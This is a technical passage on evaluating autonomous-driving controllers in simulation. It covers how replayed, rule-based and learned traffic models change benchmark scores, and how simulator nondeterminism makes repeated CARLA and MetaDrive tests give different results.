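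Replay can also make a controller look better than it is. The recorded drivers reacted to the human in the ego vehicle, perhaps by slowing down to let that person merge. A controller that merges at the same moment benefits from that gap, even if its own approach would not have led anyone to make room. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) had the ego vehicle repeat the human's own path and scored it on nuPlan's scale of 0 to 100. The same path scored 94 in replayed traffic, where the other cars move as they did around the human, but 80 when a formula moved them and 76 when a trained network did.

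*MixSim* (2023) infers each recorded vehicle's route and has a learned controller drive along it, so the vehicle keeps its destination but can brake for the ego vehicle.

In a scripted event, the test author decides what happens and when. A pedestrian might start walking when the ego vehicle is 25 metres away, and the author can vary that distance or the walking speed. The ego vehicle triggers the pedestrian's movement but doesn't affect it afterwards. If the pedestrian starts 2 metres from a lane 3.5 metres wide and walks at 1.5 m/s, he is in the lane from 1.3 to 3.7 seconds after the trigger. A car travelling at 10 m/s arrives after 2.5 seconds and has to brake, but one travelling at 5 m/s arrives after 5 seconds, when the lane is clear. A controller that drives slowly therefore gets through the event without having to respond to the pedestrian.

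Controllers can also learn the scripts that other road users follow. *Bench2Drive* consists of 220 short CARLA routes with safety-critical scenarios. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) warn that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse training scenarios at test time, so a good score may come from memorisation. Their benchmark uses paired routes to test whether the driving generalises.

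### The Intelligent Driver Model

Rule-based traffic reacts throughout the run. A widely used rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

```
acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s*/s)²]
s* = s0 + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))
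```

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | Speed the driver wants on an empty road | 20 m/s |
| T | Desired time headway, the time the driver wants to stay behind the car ahead | 1.5 s or 1.0 s |
| s0 | Smallest gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| δ | How late the acceleration fades as the car approaches v0 | 4 |

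The term with v0 stops the car from accelerating beyond its desired speed. The last term makes it brake when the actual gap s falls well below the desired gap s*, which grows with the car's speed and with how quickly it is closing on the vehicle ahead.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to change into a lane where cars travel at a steady 15 m/s. It is 5 metres long and needs 10 metres free at each end, so it needs a gap of 25 metres. In steady traffic, the acceleration and Δv are both zero, and the formula gives

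```
s = (s0 + v·T) / √(1 − (v/v0)^4)
```

With T = 1.5 seconds, the gap is 29.6 metres and the ego vehicle fits. With T = 1.0 second at the same speed, the gap is 20.6 metres, which is more than 4 metres too short. The gap is wide enough only if T is at least 1.24 seconds. If a tester drew T uniformly from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds, about 56% of drivers would leave enough room, compared with all of them if T were fixed at 1.5 seconds.

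If the ego vehicle moves into the middle of the longer gap anyway, at 15 m/s, the follower is left with 12.3 metres and brakes at 4.9 m/s². In the shorter gap, it is left with 7.8 metres and brakes at 6.1 m/s². Hagedorn and colleagues criticise this behaviour in nuPlan, where IDM cars ignore a car trying to change into their lane and then brake too hard when it enters. A test that counts only collisions gives such a merge the full score because the simulated follower always gives way, whereas a real driver might react late or close the gap.

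At a junction, traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can be less cooperative than real traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows an IDM car taking its right of way without regard to the ego vehicle, because the formula considers only the car ahead. In the paper's tests, with the same imitation-trained ego controller, the rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle is 2.33% in IDM traffic and 1.45% in the paper's learned traffic.

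### Random driver imperfection

IDM is deterministic, but some traffic simulators add randomness to represent inattentive drivers. The Krauss model, which SUMO offers, first computes the highest speed at which a car can safely follow the one ahead, within the limits of its acceleration and desired speed. It then subtracts a random amount between zero and σ·a·Δt, where σ is the driver's imperfection (between 0 and 1), a is the car's maximum acceleration and Δt is the length of a time step. With σ = 0.5, a = 2.6 m/s² and one-second steps, the reduction is at most 1.3 m/s.

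An imperfect Krauss driver errs only by dawdling, never by following too closely. Raising σ therefore makes traffic slower and less regular without adding drivers who misjudge a gap.

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) describes an early test of this effect on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller chose manoeuvres on a three-lane motorway in SUMO, in 100 one-minute scenarios per setting. When σ rose from 0 to 0.5, collisions went from 2 to 3 with moderately slow traffic and from 2 to 4 with slower traffic. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. SUMO's safety mechanisms were active for all the other cars, so Makantasis and colleagues attribute the collisions to the ego vehicle. When they added hand-written rules that blocked unsafe lane changes and enforced a safe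 distance, there were no collisions at either value of σ.

### Density, starting positions, driving style and rare acts

"Varied traffic" may refer to four changes. Density affects how often a usable gap appears. Starting positions determine which gap the ego vehicle meets first, even if the drivers are the same. Driving style, such as the headway T, changes how a gap develops once the cars are moving. A rare act, such as running a red light or stopping for no visible reason, departs from the patterns the controller has learned.

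If a tester varies all four factors together, they cannot tell from a failure which one mattered. Changing one at a time requires holding the others fixed, which is difficult in CARLA because its background traffic may differ between reruns. The simplest such test sweeps the size of the gap in oncoming traffic.

Makantasis and colleagues varied traffic density in a simpler simulator where the other cars kept a constant speed. They trained their controller with one car entering the road every two seconds. It had no collisions in 100 scenarios at that density, or in 100 at each of two lower densities, but it had two collisions at one car per second. These numbers are again small, but density had a clearer effect on progress. The controlled car spent 73% of the time at its desired speed in the lightest traffic and 56% in the densest.

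### Learned road users and their realism

In learned traffic, the vehicles are controlled by a neural network, usually trained on recorded driving. Hagedorn and colleagues use SMART, which has a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements and predicts each vehicle's next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their version chooses a new movement every half second, based on the previous second of traffic. Cars controlled by SMART react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, make U-turns and sometimes stop at the roadside.

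A network such as SMART can produce varied behaviour from the same starting situation if the simulator samples from its predicted probabilities. Hagedorn and colleagues always take the most probable movement to keep the simulation deterministic, and they leave tests with random behaviour to future work. Their SMART traffic behaves in more varied ways than IDM traffic, but it still responds to each situation in only one way.

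Learned road users also make driving errors that people rarely make. In the 2024 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for realistic simulated traffic, the best entries had collision rates of about 4% and left the road in 1 to 2% of cases, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. The humans in the recordings almost never did either. After a collision in such traffic, an engineer first has to find out whether the controller under test or the learned road user was at fault.

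The challenge scores realism by comparing the simulated vehicles' speeds, distances and collisions with those in the recordings. IDM scores 0.62 and SMART 0.76 in the comparison by Hagedorn and colleagues. On nuPlan data, IDM cars deviate from the recorded paths by an average of 9.6 metres over 8 seconds, and SMART cars by 0.75 metres. The self-play vehicles of Cornelisse and colleagues rarely crash but score 0.629 under a slightly different procedure. Avoiding collisions is therefore not enough to make simulated traffic realistic.

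The scores have a ceiling below 1. Even the recorded human drives score only 0.476 on the speed component. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, discusses the benchmark's limitations and asks whether any single number can measure how human-like a controller is. For testing, the most important gap is how other road users respond when the ego vehicle does something no human did in the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* addresses this gap with 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from its recorded behaviour.

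### Changing only the driver model

Two studies keep the controllers and scenarios in nuPlan fixed and change how the other vehicles move. The controllers plan a path, which a lower-level program turns into steering and acceleration. The score combines progress, comfort and distance from danger, and falls to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road.

Hagedorn and colleagues test thirteen controllers in both IDM and SMART traffic. On Val14, a set of 1,090 mostly easy scenarios, switching from IDM to SMART lowers the scores of controllers trained by imitation by 5.2 points on average and those of hand-written controllers by 2. CaRL, the only controller trained by reinforcement learning, falls from 93 to 90 and ranks first in SMART traffic. Their table shows few changes of order on Val14, mostly between controllers with similar scores, although Hagedorn and colleagues argue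 that IDM distorts rankings.

Peng and colleagues replace IDM with a diffusion model, a network that produces motion by removing noise step by step. Both studies use a set of difficult scenarios called Test14-hard, and their scores in IDM traffic agree to within about a point. In learned traffic they diverge:

| Controller | Kind | IDM, Hagedorn | SMART, Hagedorn | IDM, Peng | Diffusion, Peng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
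| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 85 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| Recorded human path | No controller | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that their traffic gives a fairer picture of learned controllers. The traffic may instead favour these controllers because it stays close to the kind of recordings they learned from. The recorded path in the last row cannot react to anything, so it should score 86 only if the surrounding traffic stays close to the recording. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react to it, and the rest replay their recorded paths.

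Results in fully replayed traffic fit this explanation. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the reinforcement-learned controller, reports that the imitation-learned Diffusion Planner scores 90 on Val14 in replayed traffic but 83 in IDM traffic. The CaRL controller scores 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, so Diffusion Planner depends more on traffic behaving as it did in the recordings. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but it is evidence about only one reinforcement-learned controller, and that controller was trained in the same kind of IDM traffic.

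### How a controller comes to exploit its traffic

In traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a forced merge usually succeeds because the car behind brakes as soon as the ego vehicle is in its lane. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can learn from many such merges that it need not leave the car behind room to react. Unless the reward penalises making others brake, training gives the controller little incentive to leave more room. The controller then exploits the driver model's braking response without representing that model separately.

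Hagedorn and colleagues look for this effect in lane changes at three traffic densities, with ten scenarios at each. They report that CaRL was trained in IDM traffic. Each cell gives the score in IDM traffic and then in SMART traffic:

| Controller | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
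| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

Hagedorn and colleagues interpret CaRL's drop of 37 points at high density as sensitivity to its training traffic. That is plausible, but PlanTF learned from recordings and also drops, by 32 points. Ten of the thirteen controllers lose points at high density, where the paper notes that a lane change is often impossible in SMART traffic. With ten scenarios, a single failure can move a score by up to ten points. CaRL's IDM scores of 63, 38 and 66 show no steady relation to density, which suggests that the particular scenarios matter a great deal.

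A clearer test would be to train the same algorithm once in IDM traffic and once in SMART traffic, then test each controller in both kinds of traffic. If each did best in the traffic it was trained in, that would be strong evidence that it had at least specialised to that traffic, if not exploited it. Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL against SMART cars as a next step.

### Traffic made of other learning controllers

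Another option is to let the other vehicles learn too. Sharif and Marijan did this in CARLA with six reinforcement-learning algorithms in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies* (2021, last revised 2023), though the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each controller steered from small camera images and trained among other learning cars and a few that ran automatically. They then tested all six together, and each one alone, on a straight road, a T-junction, a crossroads, a roundabout and a merge. Each test had 50 episodes of 5,000 steps.

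The controller trained with the A3C algorithm did best overall. Removing the traffic sometimes helped the other controllers and sometimes harmed them. On the straight road, the DQN controller's error rate for leaving its lane, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.7 in traffic to 0.1 alone. On the roundabout, the TD3 controller did worse without traffic. Its lane-error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.55, and its rate of collisions with roadside objects from 0 to 0.59. An empty road may have been unfamiliar to a controller that had trained only in traffic.

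The results do not isolate the effect of other road users, because the six controllers drove at the same time and each one's errors could disturb the others. Sharif and Marijan also report only one set of results per algorithm, so A3C may have done better because of a lucky training run. None of their controllers trained for more than 1.6 million steps.

Cornelisse and colleagues train for 2 billion steps, more than a thousand times as many. The traffic around each vehicle improves as their self-play network does, which *TerraZero* describes as an automatic curriculum of harder interactions. Their 99.8% success rate comes from 10,000 unseen scenarios, in which 0.44% of vehicles collide and 0.31% leave the road.

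These scenarios last only 9 seconds and contain no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Some vehicles start beside their goals and hardly need to move. Excluding these vehicles lowers the success rate on the training scenarios from 99.84% to 99.4%. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate one crash per 30 minutes of driving, which they describe as well below human ability.

The controller is also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In the training data, fewer than 2% of goals lie behind the vehicle. Cornelisse and colleagues built 13 scenarios with such goals for 27 vehicles, and the share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training on those 13 scenarios restored it to 100%. The network learned the new manoeuvre quickly, but this result does not show whether it could make a U-turn on other roads.

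Self-play has its own version of the exploitation problem. If two copies of a network meet where the road narrows, both can rely on a convention that emerged in training, such as the faster car going first. A human driver may not know this convention, so a low collision rate among copies is weak evidence that the network would drive safely among people. To reduce this risk, *SPACeR* rewards vehicles for driving like a model trained on human data.

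Larger systems crash far less often. Cornelisse and colleagues cite between 100,000 and a million kilometres per crash for Gigaflow, compared with about 10 kilometres for their own vehicles. Gigaflow's figure also comes from self-play, and the system trains entirely on synthetic maps. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had not connected such large-scale controllers to established benchmarks, and proposes a benchmark to close this gap.

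### Realistic or deliberately difficult traffic

A failure probability can describe ordinary driving only if the simulated traffic is realistic on average, but little happens in most runs with such traffic. At one crash per 100,000 kilometres and an average speed of 50 km/h, a tester would have to simulate an average of 2,000 hours of driving for each crash. Difficult traffic produces failures much faster, which makes it useful for finding faults and for adversarial training, but the failure rate then depends on how the tester chose the difficulty.

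Test14-hard shows how much that choice can matter. It contains the 20 scenarios of each type, out of 100 candidates, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. In SMART traffic, CaRL leads PDM-Closed by one point on Val14 and by eight on Test14-hard. Part of the larger lead may reflect better handling of hard interactions, as Hagedorn and colleagues believe, but selecting the scenarios where PDM-Closed did worst will also favour its competitors.

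Difficult traffic can also make success impossible for the ego vehicle, as in some of the dense lane changes. In such scenes, staying in its lane may be the best available decision, even though the vehicle makes less progress. Before counting a failure against the controller, a tester should check that some feasible sequence of actions would have avoided it.

For a reinforcement-learned controller, tests in realistic traffic give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than tests in difficult scenarios, which should be reported separately as a search for weaknesses. Neither kind of test should use only the driver model from training. Replacing it with a single learned model is also risky, because SMART and nuPlan-R report opposite results. Testers should therefore run the same scenarios with several driver models and report the score for each.

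## Why the same simulated test can end differently

In CARLA, reruns of the same test often differ even when the tester fixes the driver model, the starting positions and every seed. The oncoming car in the left turn may arrive slightly earlier in one rerun, and the ego vehicle may then wait where it previously turned. This variation comes from the simulation software. Engineers originally built much of this software for computer games, whose players want smooth, fast responses, and hardly any players need two games to unfold identically.

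### One cycle of a game engine

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a program for making games and films. Chance and colleagues describe the engine's work as a loop with three stages. The engine first reads the inputs, such as the controller's steering and throttle commands. It then advances the physics by a time step dt, computing forces, speeds, positions and contacts. Finally, it renders the scene, including the images for virtual cameras. If the physics needs smaller time steps than the rendering, the engine repeats the second stage several times before it renders.

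Games have to run in real time on computers of different speeds, so many set each time step, dt, to the time the previous cycle took. This changes the physics slightly, because the result of a calculation in steps depends on the length of the step. The simplest method multiplies the current speed by dt to get the distance covered, then reduces the speed. A car braking from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² should stop after 18.75 metres, but this method gives 19.13 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 18.90 metres with steps of 0.02 seconds. More accurate methods reduce the difference, but with a variable step the outcome still depends on how busy the computer was.

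Driving simulators offer two settings to reduce timing variation. A fixed time step advances the simulation by the same amount of time at each step, and synchronous mode makes the simulator wait for the controller before it continues. Chance and colleagues used both settings, but their reruns still differed.

### Thread order, clocks, start-up and collisions

An engine divides its work among threads, parts of a program that run in parallel, and the operating system influences which thread finishes first. Suppose two simulated cars are moving toward the same gap. If the traffic program updates car A first, A takes the gap and B brakes, but in the next run it may update B first. Chance and colleagues suspect that thread scheduling is a major cause of the variation they measured, although they did not prove it.

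Some programs schedule events by the computer's clock when they should use simulated time. In an example from Osikowicz and colleagues, a slow machine needs 10 real seconds for each simulated second and a fast one needs 2. A traffic light that changed after 10 real seconds would change after 1 simulated second on the slow machine and 5 on the fast one.

Reruns can also differ before the controller acts. The simulator first has to load the map, place the vehicles and start the sensors. If it runs one extra 0.05-second step before the first observation, an oncoming car travelling at 15 m/s starts 75 centimetres further along.

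Collisions magnify existing differences between runs. The point and angle of contact strongly affect how two bodies move afterwards, so a displacement too small to see before an impact can become a large one after it.

### The disagreement over rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that such tiny deviations, especially in the positions of surrounding vehicles, grow until they change the outcome of a test.

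Chance and colleagues consider it a misconception that floating-point arithmetic itself makes repeated runs differ. If the same program runs on the same hardware with the same configuration and order of operations, it makes the same rounding errors every time, so the results may be slightly wrong but are identical across runs.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Thread order determines the order of the additions, and because of rounding, a different order gives a slightly different sum. The difference may then grow. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶ metres that doubled every tenth of a second would exceed 1 centimetre in under five seconds. A threshold in the controller or the traffic program could turn the difference into a different action sooner.

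Chance and colleagues have the better argument about the remedy, because fixing the order of operations would remove the initial difference, while using more digits would only make it smaller. However, neither study isolates the effect. In preliminary tests of Unreal Engine by Chance and colleagues, neither the strict floating-point option nor several other determinism settings significantly reduced the variation. This would make sense if the order of operations was still changing.

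### Measuring the drift of scripted cars

Osikowicz and colleagues start from measurements published in 2022 by Chance and colleagues, who ran six tests at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6. In these tests, cars and pedestrians either met without contact or collided. The cars followed fixed points 10 centimetres apart, so no learned controller was involved. Chance and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times and gave the computer other work, up to about 95% of its capacity. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at every tenth of a second and reported the largest value.

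The largest deviation between runs of the same test was 59 centimetres. Chance and colleagues had set a tolerance of 1 centimetre, reasoning that a tolerance of 1 metre could not separate a collision from a near miss. Cars that did not collide stayed within the tolerance at loads up to 75% and exceeded it at higher loads. After a collision, the cars involved exceeded it at every load. In one test, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later a second, uninvolved car also began to deviate. They therefore recommend ending a run at the first collision. With that rule and a load of at most 75%, the largest deviation was 0.98 centimetres, just within the tolerance.

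When pedestrians were simulated on their own, their positions varied by no more than a trillionth of a metre, which is small enough to be rounding error in the calculation of the deviation. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but did not eliminate it, which supports the suspicion that scheduling contributes to the variation. Tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the variation by only 2%.

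A test can meet the tolerance despite a rare bad run. Chance and colleagues take the maximum over time and road users because an average could hide such a run, but the standard deviation itself averages over runs. If 999 runs agree and one is 30 centimetres away, the standard deviation is 0.95 centimetres and the test meets the tolerance. Rare deviations did occur in their initial testing, where 997 of 1,000 tests were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. The greatest distance of any single run from the mean would be a safer measure.

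Their limits of 75% load and 1 centimetre apply to one computer and an old version of CARLA. More useful to other testers is the method for finding such limits, which has five stages:

1. Choose the road users, their fixed paths and the tolerance, and include tests with and without collisions.
2. Fix the simulator's time step, seeds and version.
3. Check the computer's memory, then vary the load and other outside conditions one at a time.
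4. Repeat each test, increasing the number of repeats tenfold until the largest deviation settles.
5. Identify which conditions have to be restricted to stay within the tolerance.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning would face the same disturbances as these scripted cars. While keeping its lane, it would probably correct a deviation of a few centimetres, but a deviation that small might change its manoeuvre if it was close to its threshold for "go".

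### Soft and hard flakiness

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how such variation changes test results. The journal version followed in 2024. They give each run a score f for each requirement, for example the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car. The run fails if f is at or below a threshold. For n runs of the same test they define:

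```
soft flakiness = max(f_1, ..., f_n) − min(f_1, ..., f_n)
hard flakiness = true if at least one run passes and at least one fails
```

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 metres. If the ego vehicle passes a cyclist at 2.0 metres in one run and 1.2 metres in another, the soft flakiness is 0.8 metres, but both runs pass. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.4 metres, the soft flakiness is 0.2 metres, but the test is hard flaky because one run passes and the other fails.

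Amini and colleagues ran every test ten times in five set-ups, using CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator. The four main requirements were to stay in lane, keep away from vehicles, keep away from fixed objects and reach the destination. The fifth set-up tested only lane keeping, on a road without traffic. Each range below covers the requirements in that set-up. The last column counts tests whose soft flakiness exceeded 5% of the largest value for the same requirement and set-up.

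| Set-up | Kind of controller | Tests | Hard flaky | Soft flaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | Hand-written | 1,000 | 4–16% | 4–65% |
| CARLA, Pylot | Several networks plus hand-written control | 1,000 | 0–6% | 4–23% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | Imitation | 100 | 0–40% | 4–98% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Supplied with the simulator | 1,000 | 23–74% | 46–68% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping only | Same driver | 1,000 | 1% | 13% |

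The soft rates can mislead because they are relative to the largest variation in each set-up. Transfuser's 98% is for reaching the destination, where the variation was tiny and no test changed between pass and fail. In the BeamNG town, 74% of tests were hard flaky for distance to vehicles but only 46% were soft flaky, so many results must have changed because a small change in distance took them across the threshold.

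The last two rows use the same driver and simulator, but for lane keeping, 67% of tests were hard flaky in the town, compared with 1% on the empty road. A low rate on a simple road is therefore no evidence that the same set-up will give repeatable results at a busy junction.

Amini and colleagues attribute the difference between Pylot and Transfuser to their designs. Transfuser uses one network to turn sensor data into commands, so a slightly different image can alter the steering directly, while Pylot's separate control program may correct part of the error. For lane keeping, 40% of Transfuser's tests were hard flaky, compared with 1% of Pylot's, but for distance to vehicles Transfuser did slightly better, with 4% to Pylot's 6%. The explanation may also apply to reinforcement-learned controllers that steer from images, but none of the five set-ups includes one.

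Amini and colleagues report that both simulators also add random noise to every camera image. If no seed controls that noise, the controller receives different images even when every vehicle is in the same place. The two networks themselves returned the same output for the same input.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs for each of 40 flaky tests. In one test, the streets disappeared beneath the car, which is physically impossible. In 11, the driving became unstable, for instance when a vehicle began turning around itself. In the other 28, the driving looked ordinary but the runs ended differently, so discarding strange-looking runs would have left most of the flakiness in place.

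### Searching for failures with unreliable tests

Search programs generate scenarios and keep those in which the controller does worst. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each scenario once with one that ran it ten times and kept the worst score. With Pylot, the single-run search found 19 scenarios that violated the required distance to other vehicles, and the ten-run search found 66. They conclude that flakiness can substantially affect the outcome of a search. For CARLA's built-in driver, they report 0 and 645 violations of the same requirement, but these figures do not fit the paper's count of only 66 hard-flaky tests.

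The ten-run search also used 10,000 simulations, compared with 1,000 for the single-run search. Running 10,000 random scenarios once each would have found about 190 failures if the failure rate had stayed the same. New scenarios may therefore be a better use of computing time than reruns if the only goal is to find failures. Developers need reruns to learn whether a failure will recur or whether a change to the controller has fixed it.

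Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict flakiness from a scenario's settings and its scores after a single run. The Pylot classifier identified 76% of the soft-flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were soft flaky. The BeamNG classifier identified 93% with no false positives, but its task was easier because at least 68% of the BeamNG tests were soft flaky. All the classifiers predict changes in score, which don't always turn a pass into a fail.

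How much simulation time the classifier saves overall depends on how often a team will use it. With Pylot, a search guided by classifiers needed 3,631 simulations to reach scores close to those of a simple rerun rule that needed 7,391. With BeamNG, the guided search needed slightly more simulations than the simple rule. The training data came from running each of 1,000 tests ten times, which would take 39 days on one machine at Pylot's average of 5.6 minutes per run. A new simulator or controller may require new training data.

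### Ten reruns in CARLA and MetaDrive

Only the work of Osikowicz and colleagues includes a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Their first study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), found that 31.3% of 128 scenarios in CARLA 0.9.10.1 were flaky over ten runs. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle and a red car blocked each other in one run. In other runs, the ego vehicle passed safely, hit the red car, or hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

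In the later and larger study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times in CARLA 0.9.15. The controller was TransFuser++, a network trained by imitation learning that drives using a camera, LiDAR and a speedometer. The results differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those had three or more different results. The other 124 gave the same result every time, although the traces differed between runs in all 220 scenarios.

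They count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changes between runs. A scenario with two collisions in one run and one in another would therefore count, even though both runs fail. In one of their examples, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and they collide in both runs, but the ego vehicle can continue in only one of them. The share of scenarios that change between pass and fail may therefore be lower than 43.6%, and that percentage is not directly comparable with the hard-flaky rates of Amini and colleagues.

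In MetaDrive, a small network trained with PPO steered the car using laser distance measurements. Only 3 of 1,000 randomly generated scenarios were flaky. In one of them, the car sometimes stayed in the middle lane and completed the route without a collision, and sometimes moved to the right lane and hit the pavement. This is direct evidence that a reinforcement-learned controller can take a different path when a scenario is rerun, though it rarely did in these tests.

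The two experiments differ in their scenarios and requirements as well as their simulators and controllers, so the rates of 43.6% and 0.3% do not show which simulator or controller is more reliable. MetaDrive's scenarios, for example, have no pedestrians, cyclists or stop signs. MetaDrive also gave the PPO controller mostly the same observations in repeated runs, so the low rate does not show that PPO protects against nondeterminism. Testing this controller under run-to-run differences like those in CARLA would show how strongly it reacts to them.

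For each requirement, Osikowicz and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the violation count over ten runs, then average it over the flaky scenarios. In CARLA, the least stable requirements are keeping up with traffic (0.47) and avoiding collisions with vehicles (0.32). All others average below 0.1. Part of the variation in collisions may come from scoring, because CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection.

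They are too generous in regarding the requirements with low averages as reliably testable, because a requirement that few scenarios test will have a low average however unstable it is. Collisions with pedestrians, for example, average 0.01 but reach 0.63 in the worst scenario. A team that cares about pedestrians should look at the scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses the car's path, not at the average.

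### How similar two traces are

To compare two traces, Osikowicz and colleagues treat each observation and action as a list of numbers. They calculate the cosine of the angle between corresponding lists, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the results:

```
S = product over all elements k of (cosine_k + 1)/2
```

In CARLA, the average S falls below 10% after 12 seconds, but because S is a product, many small differences can make it this low. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds contain 240 observations and 240 actions. If all 480 elements are equally similar, a product of 10% requires a similarity of 0.1^(1/480), or about 99.5%, for each, which is a difference of only about 0.5% per element.

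The value also depends on the recording rate. With ten steps per second and the same 0.5% difference, the product would be 32% after 12 seconds. Comparing values from simulations with different step lengths or durations would be misleading.

Cosine similarity can also miss important differences because it ignores the overall magnitude of the values. With no braking or steering, throttles of 0.2 and 0.8 count as identical. Comparing full throttle with full braking gives a factor of 0.5. For a tester checking whether two runs are diverging, the distance between the cars in metres is easier to interpret.

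MetaDrive's traces were 95.4% similar on average after 120 seconds, and only 71 of 1,500 scenarios showed any difference between traces. If the average covers the same scenarios, the 1,429 identical ones account for 95.3 percentage points of it, and the average similarity of the other 71 is only about 3%.

### Where the first difference appears

The position of the first difference suggests its source. A trace alternates between observations and actions, starting with an observation, so odd positions are observations and even positions are actions. A first difference in an observation points to the simulator, while one in an action points to the controller, which has responded differently to the same input. Osikowicz and colleagues swap the odd and even positions in one passage of their method but apply them correctly in their results.

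In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios first differed within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, 58 of the 71 diverging scenarios first differed in the first or second observation. In nine others, the controller's action differed first, and the remaining four diverged later. Unseeded sampling of actions is very unlikely to explain those nine, because it would have made almost all 1,500 scenarios diverge.

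Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that start-up is the usual cause and that repairing it could make CARLA much more repeatable. The timing fits a start-up cause, although unseeded camera noise would also make the first observation differ, even with the vehicles in identical positions. It is less certain that the repair would help that much, because once two runs differ at the start, we cannot tell from their traces whether thread order would have separated them a few seconds later. Researchers could test this by loading the same saved state into both runs, checking the vehicles' true positions and measuring how long the runs take to diverge.

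### Removing the nondeterminism

A team can try to make its simulation repeatable, but each measure has a cost:

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time step and synchronous mode | Variable steps and late sensor data | The test hides the controller's computing delay |
| Seeds for traffic, lights and sensor noise | Uncontrolled random generators | One set of seeds covers only one sequence of events |
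| A limit on computer load | Changes in thread scheduling | Fewer simulations run at once |
| End of the run at the first collision | Drift after contact | Later collisions go unrecorded |
| One software version on one kind of computer | Differences between installations | The tests miss improvements and corrections |
| A simpler simulator | Complex parallel physics and rendering | Fewer kinds of road user and less realistic sensors |

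Limiting a machine to 75% of capacity when it could run at 95% cuts its work by about a fifth. The settings also don't guarantee repeatable results. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could find in CARLA, held the traffic lights' starting states constant, and used both synchronous mode and the traffic program's deterministic mode, but the built-in driver still had hard-flaky rates of 4 to 16%.

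Newer CARLA releases may be more deterministic, but the evidence is limited. Osikowicz and colleagues report that the latest release is claimed to improve determinism, particularly in traffic management, and includes a few tests for it. Elsewhere they call 0.9.15 the latest release, so the claim may refer to the version in which they found 96 flaky scenarios. They recommend running the included tests before an experiment but warn that these cannot cover every scenario. A team using a later release should repeat its own scenarios before relying on the claim.

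In reinforcement learning, a nondeterministic simulator can also affect training. Even with all training seeds fixed, a second training run may give the controller different experience, which can produce a different controller. Saving the trained network allows later tests to use the same controller, but does not make its training reproducible.

### Repeating runs or replaying decisions

The other response is to accept the variation and run each scenario several times. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a preliminary check of at least 30 scenarios with ten runs of each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. At the same speed, ten runs of all 220 Bench2Drive scenarios would take 183 hours, instead of 18 for one run of each. Ten runs can still miss a rare result.

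Repeated runs of one fully specified test give an estimate of p(x), its chance of failure. p(x) depends on the simulator and computer as well as the controller. Chance and colleagues measured drift that grew with processor load, so a controller might fail more often because another program was running. Testers therefore shouldn't treat this variation as a substitute for realistic sensor noise or traffic.

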